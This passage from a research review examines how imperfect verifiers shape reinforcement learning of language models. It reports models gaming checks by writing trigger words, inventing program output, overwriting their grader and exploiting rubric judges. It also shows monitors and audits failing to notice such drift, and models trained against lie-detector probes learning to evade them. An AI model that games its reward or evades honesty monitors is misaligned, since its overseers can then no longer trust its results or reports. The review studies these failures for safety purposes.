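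### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The formula for J assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of passing, but many real verifiers' errors depend on what an answer looks like. If a judge accepts any answer that begins with a certain phrase, the model can learn to write the phrase. Its wrong answers then pass more often, so α rises during training.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors in a setting where they could always calculate the true reward. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and built specific errors into an otherwise faultless verifier. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new questions, with four answers to each. After training, they tested each model on 500 further questions.

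| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 21% | 16% |
| Faultless | 86% | 94% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82% | 87% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84% | 80% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85% | 93% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct number | 69% | 54% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64% | 54% |
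| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2% |

Random errors mostly caused a *delay*, meaning that accuracy rose more slowly but ended near its normal level. However, OLMo3 finished well below that level when the verifier randomly rejected half of its correct answers. Wrong rejections that depended on formatting also caused a delay, as the models first stopped using the rejected format and then learned the arithmetic. The models still learned when the verifier rejected every correct answer in English. Qwen3 switched to Chinese, and OLMo3 inserted repeated words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

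Accepting near misses led to a *plateau*, in which accuracy rises but settles well below its normal level. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass. When all four answers to a question pass, none has an advantage, so training did almost nothing to make the models more precise.

The word "Certainly" also led to a plateau. The models learned to begin with the word and then usually solved the problem correctly, but they received the full reward whether or not the sum was right. With "python", accuracy collapsed. The models learned to write a Python program, which they couldn't run, and made up its output. For the sum above, which equals 79.637, one such answer was −33.054.

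J alone would not predict the collapse. A verifier with the "python" rule never rejects a correct answer, so β is zero and J can't be negative. The formula therefore predicts slower learning or none, but the models ended up worse at arithmetic than before training. J averages over all wrong answers, so it doesn't distinguish between two ways of answering. If ordinary solutions are right 20% of the time, they pass at that same rate. A Python-style answer is almost never right but passes every time, so training shifts the model towards it.

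### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues calculate a trigger's *conditional advantage* to explain why one trigger causes a plateau and another a collapse. They take the untrained model's answers that contain the trigger, calculate the advantage each would have had with a faultless verifier, and average these advantages. A positive average means answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group.

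The researchers then trained OLMo3 about 60 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four examples follow.

| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
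| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first. They tended to appear in correct solutions, so rewarding correct solutions also made the phrases more common. The model still learned some arithmetic before the phrase alone was enough for a full reward.

When the conditional advantage was negative, the result depended on how common the phrase was. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt's instructions, and the model learned to repeat the instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was less common, and most rewarded answers did not contain it, so training made it even rarer and the model learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

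The verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much damage training will do. It measures how often the untrained model's wrong answers pass, but the damage depends on what the model can learn to do. A verifier that randomly accepted half of all wrong answers did little harm, while a rule that accepts one rare kind of wrong answer can cause a collapse even if its error rate is very low at first.

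Egashira and colleagues also found that a verifier with a lower error rate can do more harm. They changed the rule that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct number so that it accepted them only above or only below it. The one-sided rule accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but both models finished with lower accuracy than under the two-sided rule, especially OLMo3. This is probably because the reward now pushed them consistently in one direction.

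The same error can also affect models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" in its solutions, so that rule didn't harm it. But its accuracy collapsed in most settings when the verifier accepted near misses, an error that caused only a plateau in the other models.

### Why a trigger that worked half the time was not exploited

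In a further experiment, the "python" rule accepted wrong answers only some of the time. When it accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen3 began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the rule and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

Gupta and Joshi attribute this to the trigger's low conditional advantage. That can't be the whole explanation, because the conditional advantage is the same when the rule always works, and in that case accuracy collapses. The two cases differ in how much reward the trigger earns. A Python-style answer is almost always wrong, so under the 50% rule it passes about half the time. Once ordinary solutions are right more than half the time, they earn more reward than Python-style answers, and training makes the Python style less common.

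Qwen3 started at 21% accuracy but could reach 50% quickly. Even without training, it reached 53% when the researchers made its word choice less random. Under the 80% rule, ordinary solutions earn more only if they are right more than 80% of the time. With a faultless verifier, Qwen3 reached only 86%, slightly above that threshold, which fits its slow and incomplete recovery.

Fresh randomness thus lowered the reward for exploiting the flaw without removing it. By the same calculation, a trigger that works half the time would still be worth learning for questions the model rarely solves.

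Using a faultless verifier at every tenth step also helped, turning the plateaus into delays. The models kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning, since only correct answers passed at every step. To prevent the collapse, the researchers had to use the faultless verifier at every second step. Three repetitions with different random seeds gave the same pattern, as did a larger model with 32 billion parameters. However, all the experiments used one arithmetic task and errors that the researchers had designed.

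### Can an audit predict the damage?

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the outcome by measuring more than an error rate. Their models had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. The program's decisions depended on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. For each decision, they could list every smallest set of features that settled it, so they could calculate exactly how good an explanation was.

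One verifier checked only whether the features cited in an explanation were enough to settle the decision. It did not penalize irrelevant features, and the model learned to cite more of them. In one example from late in training, it cited eight features when three settled the decision. On new cases, the verifier's score ended at 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.87. Another verifier checked only whether the model had named the right decision. The model got full marks almost immediately, so 137 of 150 training steps had no effect.

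Before training, the researchers showed each verifier pairs of explanations whose true quality they knew. They measured how often it scored the worse one higher, and whether it tended to score explanations too high or too low. These measurements, together with a short trial run to see whether all answers soon received the same reward, predicted which pattern would appear. A verifier that made random errors in reading the cited features could misrank more pairs than the one that ignored irrelevant features, but its errors only weakened learning. The method did not reliably predict the size of the damage. It also needs examples whose true quality is known, which are hard to obtain for the tasks where developers most need a learned verifier.

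### Errors in real verifiers

Gupta and Joshi find that whether a verifier mostly accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones depends on what it tests and who built it. Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for example by treating "1/2" and "0.5" as different. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. Four slightly different configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of correct answers written in different ways.

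Wrongly rejecting correct answers can slow learning and lower final accuracy, whereas a wrong answer key rewards bad answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes an experiment in which the key contained wrong answers that the model had produced. Training on such data gave accuracy 8% to 10% lower than training on correct data. When the model had several tries at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. Unlike a random reversal, such a key repeatedly rewards a mistake that the model already tends to make.

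Unit tests more often err by accepting incorrect programs, because a few examples can't cover everything a program should do. On 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, an automated attacker found an incorrect repair that passed the tests. Tests written by language models tended instead to reject correct repairs.

Language-model judges also tend to accept answers they should reject. One judge accepted 34% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16% of correct ones. Some judges accept answers with no content. When researchers submitted single punctuation marks or stock opening phrases as answers, Llama-3-70B accepted 81% of them on average and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6%.

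A model can learn to exploit these weaknesses during training without any deliberate attack. With one judge, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the model learned to write nothing. Verifiers that score each step of a solution can fail in the same way. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes one that penalised wrong steps but did not require progress, so the model learned to write a single, error-free sentence announcing that it would solve the problem. With another step-by-step verifier, 43% of the gain in reward came from style and disappeared when the researchers rephrased the solutions.

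More capable judges often help. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests in their programming task with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.70 with a judge of 4 billion parameters and 0.87 with one of 30 billion, compared with 0.90 for the real tests. But a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers can be misleading. In one comparison, a language model fine-tuned to write out its judgements was more accurate than a rule-based checker before training, but the policy learned to exploit its mistakes and ended up worse.

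The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters.

### Weak unit tests that did little harm

A model does not always learn to exploit an unchanging flaw in its verifier. Zhang trained a small programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 short Python problems. The verifier used the original tests, about three per problem, in one group of five runs, and a separate set of about 105 tests per problem in the other group. Of the untrained model's programs that passed the original tests, 15% failed the larger test set.

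The runs with the original tests earned 8.4 percentage points more reward in training, but the two groups did almost equally well on new problems. The runs with more tests led by 0.2 points, and Zhang could rule out a lead of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The difference was also small in two other model families. Of the 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, about half contained real mistakes. Most of the others failed because of problems with the larger test set, such as invalid inputs.

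The share of incorrect programs among the rewarded ones did not grow during training, as it would if the model were learning to exploit the weak tests. Two sets of longer runs, with 800 steps instead of 400, also showed no growth, though one set was too small to rule out a moderate increase. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, which the weak tests failed to catch.

This result probably differs from the "python" rule because no single habit worked on many problems. A program that happens to pass three weak tests for one problem gets no reward on the next. Correct programs also passed, so wrong ones usually had no advantage. Zhang's result also covers only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which may be too weak to find more general tricks.

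By contrast, when a trick works on every problem, a model can learn to use it almost every time. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model could overwrite the program that graded it. By the end of training, it did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. But models don't always learn to cheat just because they can. In another study where models could overwrite the tests, only two of eight learned to do so without having seen examples of cheating.

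### Reward models and their limited data

Researchers met this problem before verifiable rewards became common. To train chatbots, developers collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, fit a *reward model* that predicts these judgements, and train the chatbot to score well on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when this training goes too far in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They then fitted smaller reward models to its judgements and optimised answers against those.

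The true score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. When the researchers generated n answers and chose the one with the highest score, the true score followed

R = d·(a − b·d),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's typical output, and a and b depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = a/2b and is back at its starting level at d = a/b. The researchers fitted this formula to choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reward models fitted to more judgements gave higher true scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 judgements, they were hardly better than guessing.

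A reward model is fitted to a limited sample of human judgements and keeps that sample's chance errors. Suppose people have no preference between answers with and without bullet points. In 200 comparisons where this is the main difference, the bulleted answer might still win 110 times by chance, and a reward model fitted to these comparisons will slightly favour bullet points. Another 200 comparisons might have favoured plain text, but once the developer has fitted the model, the chatbot can earn a little undeserved reward by using bullet points. Collecting more judgements reduces these chance errors, but it doesn't remove biases that most of the judges share, such as a real preference for flattery.

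Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much true improvement a given amount of data can support. In their simplified model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers and says nothing about any others. Even a perfect learner can therefore do little better than choose the best of those 2M. If all of them are suitable for the prompt, the average gain in true quality is at most

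s·√(2·ln(1 + 2M)).

Increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the limit by only about a quarter, from 4.2 standard deviations to 5.2. A second limit, s·√(2K), depends on K, the distance training has moved the model from its starting point, which is the square of d in the earlier formula. Once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons, the data can't support further improvement. The reward model's score may keep rising, so a developer needs another measurement to notice that the true score has stopped improving.

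Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true improvement. The dependence on √K comes from the same kind of analysis as Russo and Zou's bound for reused data, in which the possible bias grows with the square root of the leaked information.

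## Can one tell during training that the verifier has stopped measuring the right thing?

Developers usually measure a verifier's accuracy once, before training, on a fixed set of answers. Training then makes accepted answers more common and rejected ones rarer, so the verifier increasingly checks answers that training has favoured because they pass.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 500 are correct, 475 contain ordinary mistakes and 25 contain a mistake that the verifier can't detect. The verifier accepts all the correct answers and catches 475 of the 500 wrong ones, or 95%. Training then removes the ordinary mistakes. Even if the ratio of undetectable mistakes to correct answers stays the same, 25 of every 525 answers are now wrong, and the verifier catches none of them. The pass rate has risen from 52.5% to 100%, and the share of answers the verifier judges correctly has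 fallen only from 97.5% to 95.2%.

Gupta and Joshi report a similar decline in a verifier that works without an answer key. It caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. They compared different models, and nobody has yet tracked this effect during training for verifiers that have an answer key. When the reward came from a majority vote among the model's own answers, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the average reward kept rising.

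A verifier's accuracy before training is still a rough guide. In one comparison, judges with 81% accuracy or less left a policy worse than it started, and judges with 92% or more improved it. But another verifier was far more accurate than a rule-based checker on fixed answers, yet added only 0.8 points when developers trained with it.

### Two worlds with the same training record

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that even a complete record of a training run can't guarantee that a developer will notice when the verifier has stopped measuring the right thing. The record in the proof contains every prompt, answer and verdict, along with the model's parameters and everything one can calculate from them, but its only information about correctness is the verdicts.

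In their main example, a model has to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, and the verifier checks only the last two digits. The user might need only those two digits, in which case every accepted answer is correct, or the whole sequence, in which case some accepted answers are wrong. The prompts, verifier, starting model, training algorithm and random numbers are the same in both cases.

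1. Both runs begin with the same parameters and an empty record.
2. The same random numbers select the same prompt and produce the same answer.
3. The verifier checks only the last two digits, so it gives the same verdict.
4. The algorithm makes the same update, and both records gain the same entry.

Repeating these steps keeps the records identical throughout training, so an alarm that depends only on the record sounds in both worlds or in neither. If the monitor also makes random choices, the alarms in the two worlds still agree for every outcome of those choices. A monitor that detects wrong acceptances 90% of the time in the second world therefore raises a false alarm 90% of the time in the first. Singh's argument about an attacker who waits for a certificate also uses two systems that look identical to the assessor.

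Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. However the accepted answers divide into correct and wrong, the record would be the same if the labels were swapped, so a guess about a particular answer is right under one labeling and wrong under the other. A correction based on the record also can't guarantee fewer wrong acceptances without losing correct answers, because an update that achieves this under one labeling does the opposite under the other.

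A common precaution is to penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. If K is the distance moved, measured as in the previous section, the share of wrongly accepted answers can change by at most √(K/2), which is ten percentage points for K = 0.02, but K doesn't determine whether the share rises or falls.

The theorem requires the guarantee to hold under every definition of correctness compatible with the verdicts, including absurd ones. A reader of the answers can rule many of these out. When a model's outputs shrink to the words "Thought Process:", any reader can tell that they don't solve the problem. Moya and colleagues accept that knowledge of the task can resolve the ambiguity, but it has to come from outside the record. A language model that reads the transcripts can supply some of this knowledge, though it is then another imperfect verifier.

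The reward curve alone is not enough to tell whether the verifier still measures correctness. In simulations with small policies, Moya and colleagues varied the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. With 10% wrong, correctness rose throughout the run. With 30%, it rose and then fell, and with 50%, it fell from the beginning. The reward increased in all three cases.

### What outside audits add, and what they cost

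An audit here determines whether an accepted answer is correct, for example by having an expert work through it. Each audit rules out every world in which that answer has the opposite label.

Detection alone can require fairly few checks. If 300 random accepted answers from a finished checkpoint (a saved version of the model) all prove correct, then by the rule of three, at most about 1% of its accepted answers are wrong, with 95% confidence. After further training, the check requires a new random sample.

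Moya and colleagues also use audits to correct training. Their method makes the wrong answers found by the audits less likely. A crude correction can also suppress correct answers, because the same parameters produce both. They therefore remove the part of the correction that would change how fast the overall acceptance rate grows. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the acceptance rate is the sum of the rates of correct answers and wrongly accepted ones. A correction that lowers the rate of wrongly accepted answers but doesn't change this sum must raise the rate of correct answers by the same amount.

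The researchers tested the method on the digit task with Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each prompt included a hint in which only the last two digits were right, so copying the hint earned the reward. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, with five random seeds.

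| Training method | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Verifier only | 2.2% |
| Verifier, with audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |
| Verifier, with audits of all accepted answers | 97.2% |

With the verifier alone, the model's answers passed 99.4% of the time. Auditing every accepted answer is equivalent to having a perfect verifier, so the result from auditing a quarter of them is more useful. But the experiment had only one kind of wrong acceptance, and it was very common, so audits could find it easily.

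Correction is much harder when errors are rare and audits are sparse. To estimate the right correction from a random sample, the developer has to weight each wrong answer by one divided by its chance of being audited. Suppose 5% of 1,000 accepted answers are wrong and the developer audits ten. The audits have a 60% chance of finding no wrong answers, which makes the correction zero. Each wrong answer they do find gets a weight of 100. The correction is right on average, but most individual corrections are either zero or far too strong. The guarantee also doesn't cover answers that have no chance of being audited, and it fails if the auditors are wrong.

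Choosing what to audit may help. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of models that learned from their own majority votes, in which developers obtained true labels for 20% of the problems. The labels prevented a collapse when developers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked problems at random. Targeting can therefore be better for steering a model, though estimating its error rate still requires a random sample.

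### A panel that the policy never trained against

Many tasks have no definitive answer that an auditor could establish. For these, developers often use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt, and a language model decides which criteria an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and scientific questions. They compared a weak training verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They also had a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but did not use its verdicts in training.

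Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of judgements about medical answers and 76% about scientific ones. The strong verifier agreed on 92% in both subjects. Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria in answers to 300 test prompts that the training verifier had credited since the last checkpoint. They calculated the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected.

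With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones, with no upward trend. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed much the same rise as the small one when trained against the weak verifier on medical questions.

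Some rejected credits would appear even if the policy learned nothing about the verifier. A verifier that errs at random credits a few criteria by mistake at every checkpoint, and looking only at new credits picks out these mistakes. The share of rejected credits can also rise because genuine improvements run out. But the weak verifier's reward kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off, so the policy was earning credit for something the panel did not recognise. Results on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, matched the panel's. The policy trained with the weak verifier scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the other policy was still improving at the end.

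The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake the verifier had made. Three kinds were about equally common: the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, read in something the answer did not state, or accepted an answer on the right topic when the criterion required a specific claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the other, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Inspecting the verifier's mistakes before training could therefore have shown which kinds to expect, though not how common they would become.

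The panel is expensive because each criterion needs three calls to a leading model. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that uses only the policy. They show the policy the rubric, let it write an answer, and then measure how much less likely it would have been to write the same answer without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks. In all four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training verifier's reward gave no warning, since it peaked at or near the end of every run. These results are consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the rubric's text carries information about what a good answer is, and because a correlation seen in four runs doesn't guarantee that the method will work in others.

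### An audit that falls because the policy improved

Developers often split verification into parts. One verifier may check that a mathematical answer is in the required format and another that it is correct. When the only trusted label is whether the whole task succeeded, developers may audit each verifier against that label. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that a verifier's audit score can fall to chance level even while the verifier remains perfect.

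The audit score is the probability that the verifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as one half. A perfect format checker ranks a success above any answer in the wrong format. But it gives the same mark to a success and to a wrong answer in the right format, since both satisfy the format rule. If q is the share of failures that have the right format, the perfect checker therefore scores

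(1 − q)·1 + q·½ = 1 − q/2.

As the policy learns the format, nearly all its remaining failures are well-formatted wrong answers, so q approaches 1 and the score approaches one half. The table shows 100 failures at each of three stages. The last column is for a weaker format checker, which ranks a success above a badly formatted answer only 90% of the time but above a well-formatted wrong answer 60% of the time, slightly better than chance.

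| Stage of training | Failures in the wrong format | Failures in the right format | Score of perfect format checker | Score of inferior format checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Middle | 50 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Late | 4 | 96 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

Late in training, the audit ranks the worse checker first. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the score of a perfect format checker fell from 0.922 to 0.519 as the policy improved. In an engine-design task, its score fell from 0.833 to 0.515, below that of a learned checker with small errors.

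A developer who saw such a fall might retrain the verifier on recent outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with classifiers that checked whether designs for processing heart recordings would stay within time and memory limits. The original classifiers were perfect or nearly so, yet a rule of retraining whenever the audit score fell by 0.05 would have replaced them in all four settings. Retraining them on overall success made them worse at distinguishing designs within the limits from the rest, and their average score on this task fell from 1.000 to 0.719 (0.5 is chance). When a system used the retrained classifiers to choose among 16 designs, the share of chosen designs that broke the limits rose from 14.8% to 17.9%.

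Correct labels for the component did not always prevent the damage. In one setting the score still fell to 0.765, because recent outputs contained almost no designs that broke the limits, and a classifier can't learn a boundary from examples on one side of it. Adding old outputs, including their failures, kept the score at 1.000 in every setting. Developers should therefore keep labelled failures from early in training, because collecting new ones later can take much more labelling. By the proportions in the table, collecting 100 badly formatted answers takes about 125 labelled failures early in training and 2,500 late in training.

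The retraining experiment used small classifiers and one benchmark, and nobody has repeated it with a language-model judge during reinforcement learning. One of the researchers' six advance predictions, that retraining would reliably raise the audit score in two of the settings, also failed. The formula itself is simple arithmetic and applies wherever someone audits a component against the outcome of the whole task.

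### How independent is a panel of judges?

A panel kept out of training avoids this trap if its members judge the same criterion as the training verifier. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robot policies, proposes reporting what share of a reward gain such a panel confirms. If the training verifier's average score rises by 0.30 between the first and last checkpoints and the panel's rises by 0.06, the panel confirms 20% of the gain. A negative share means the panel rates the last checkpoint lower than the first. The ratio is unreliable when the training verifier's gain is small, so the survey recommends publishing both gains. Researchers have yet to make this measurement in robotics.

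Such a panel reveals an error only if its members don't share it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often members of a panel make the same errors. Nine language models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the reference answer was the majority opinion of 100 people.

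If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, k judges carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

independent ones. The measured correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, barely more than the 71.8% its best member achieved. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and independent judges.

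Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, and the judges may draw the line between "contradicts" and "does neither" in a different place from most people. Kohli found that the shared difficulty of items explained only 7% to 14% of the gap on this dataset, depending on how finely he grouped them. The number of effective votes was also between 2.0 and 2.5 on two other reasoning datasets and on a test of which answer people prefer.

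Kohli measured correlation on ordinary inputs, whereas training searches for inputs on which the training verifier is wrong. If the panel makes the same mistakes, its approval will rise with the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe such a case. Policies trained against judges that don't reason before answering learned to exploit them, while those trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge held back for evaluation, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. The exploitation rates that Mahmoud and colleagues report are likewise lower limits, because they counted a wrong credit only when all three panel members rejected it.

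Judges on a panel can also share a mistake that comes from their instructions. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, even with the strong verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A panel is therefore more informative if some of its members use a different method, such as checking facts against a source or judging the answer as a whole. As with any test set, the panel's scores also must not be used to choose the checkpoint.

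### Conformal guarantees after retraining

Some verifiers have their own statistical guarantee. *Conformal prediction* adds a margin of error to any predictor, using held-out cases whose outcomes are known. Suppose a verifier estimates how close a robot will come to an obstacle. An engineer runs it on 99 held-out trials, sorts its errors by size and takes the 95th smallest as the margin. If the next trial comes from the same pool, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the margin 95% of the time, however good or bad the predictor is.

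The argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the cases carries no information about their errors. Gradual change in the world is enough to break this assumption. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows a real dataset on which intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered far fewer for a long period. It also describes a modified method whose coverage stayed close to 90%.

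Training against the verifier breaks exchangeability in a more damaging way, because the new policy prefers behaviour that the verifier overrates. The verifier's next error is therefore likely to be larger than most of the errors in the calibration set. *No Free Checker* points out that even filtering a robot's trials by the verifier's score changes their distribution. A failure detector calibrated on a frozen policy loses its guarantee once developers train the policy against it, and a new calibration lasts only until the next round of training. Some methods recalibrate continuously, but their guarantee applies to the long run and doesn't limit the error over any fixed number of trials. The underlying problem is known in protein engineering as feedback covariate shift, and *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that it recurs at every policy update.

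*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) recovers a guarantee by limiting how far training may move the policy from an old one that is known to be safe enough. Developers can calculate how likely each policy is to give a particular answer, so they can also calculate the ratio of the new probability to the old one. If no answer is more than three times as likely as before, and the old policy fails 1% of the time, the new one can fail at most 3% of the time.

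That simple limit is often too cautious, because the optimised policy may favour safe answers. The method therefore reweights labelled outputs of the old policy by these ratios to estimate how often each compromise between the two policies would fail. It starts from the safe policy and moves towards the optimised one step by step, with an allowance for error, stopping before the estimated risk first exceeds the permitted level. Simply picking the compromise furthest from the safe policy that still looks safe would favour estimates that happen to be too low. In use, the system draws answers from one of the policies and discards some, so that the rest follow the chosen compromise.

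The guarantee limits the average risk and assumes that the environment stays the same. The method requires extra computation and restricts how much the policy can change. Answers that the old policy almost never gave remain rare, so the method can't certify a policy that has learned to do something entirely new. The labels also have to come from a source more reliable than the training verifier. If the verifier supplies them, the guarantee limits only how often the verifier rejects an answer.

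## Does training against a lie detector make a model honest?

A lie detector for a language model is a learned verifier that scores honesty instead of correctness. Most are *probes*, simple classifiers that take as input a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). A developer can penalise the model whenever the probe flags a lie. The model may then become honest, or it may keep telling the lies that the probe misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025) obtained both results with the same data and the same type of detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

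The experiment simulates a developer with two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers don't notice lies, so they prefer a pleasing lie to the truth. Experts recognise lies and prefer the truth, but having them read everything would cost too much. The developer therefore has experts label a small share of the answers, trains a lie detector on those labels, and then sends the experts only the answers the detector flags.

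The dataset has about 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts, a question about them, and two replies, one truthful and one that the facts contradict. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. One reply describes the incident and the other denies it.

Cundy and Gleave fitted the detector to 5% of the examples, using activations from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Moving the detector's cut-off could raise the share of lies it caught from about 35% to 99.8%, but this also raised false alarms from almost none to a quarter of truthful replies. A formula then replaced the reviewers and picked one of the two replies in each remaining example. It scored a truthful reply at 1, a caught lie at −1 and an uncaught lie at 2, so it picked an uncaught lie over a truthful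 reply 73% of the time. They trained new models on these choices and measured how often the models lied.

### The break-even detection rate

Let t be the share of lies that the detector catches. If every lie has the same chance of being caught, then

average reward for a lie = t·(−1) + (1 − t)·2 = 2 − 3t.

The truth earns 1 and a lie earns 2 − 3t on average, so honesty earns more when t exceeds one third. This is Becker's condition for deterrence when every answer is inspected, the gain from lying is 1, and the penalty is 3.

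The results of training can closely match this kind of calculation. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) rewarded models both for unchecked claims, such as "this program is correct", and for claims that a checker could confirm, such as a bug report with an input that makes the program fail. If the unchecked claim always yields a reward of b, and the checked claim yields r but succeeds only with probability p, honesty about faulty programs should yield more reward on average when pr > b. In seven training conditions, covering logic puzzles, programs and school mathematics, no run above this threshold ended with a model that bluffed nearly all the time.

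Just below the threshold, some models recovered because they got better at producing valid evidence during training, which raised p. When a lottery with the same average reward at the start replaced the checker, every model trained below the threshold from the outset became a bluffer. Rewarding the checkable claim too heavily also did harm. At three times the threshold, two programming models labeled about half of all correct programs faulty.

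### Why one third was not enough

In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a detection rate of one third was far too low. When models learned from their own attempts, more than 85% of their answers were lies unless the detector caught roughly 70–75% of the lies in the dataset. An appendix to the paper puts this threshold nearer 60%. With a detector that caught 57%, the average reward for a lie in the dataset was 0.29, well below the reward for telling the truth, yet the trained model lied in 93% of its answers.

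The break-even calculation fails because the detection rate t is an average over the lies in the dataset, but the trained model writes its own lies. Training can shift the model towards lies that the detector misses, as it can with any check whose errors stay fixed, and the detection rate then falls. The success rate p also changed during training in Bottman and Oblomkov's runs, but that change favoured honesty.

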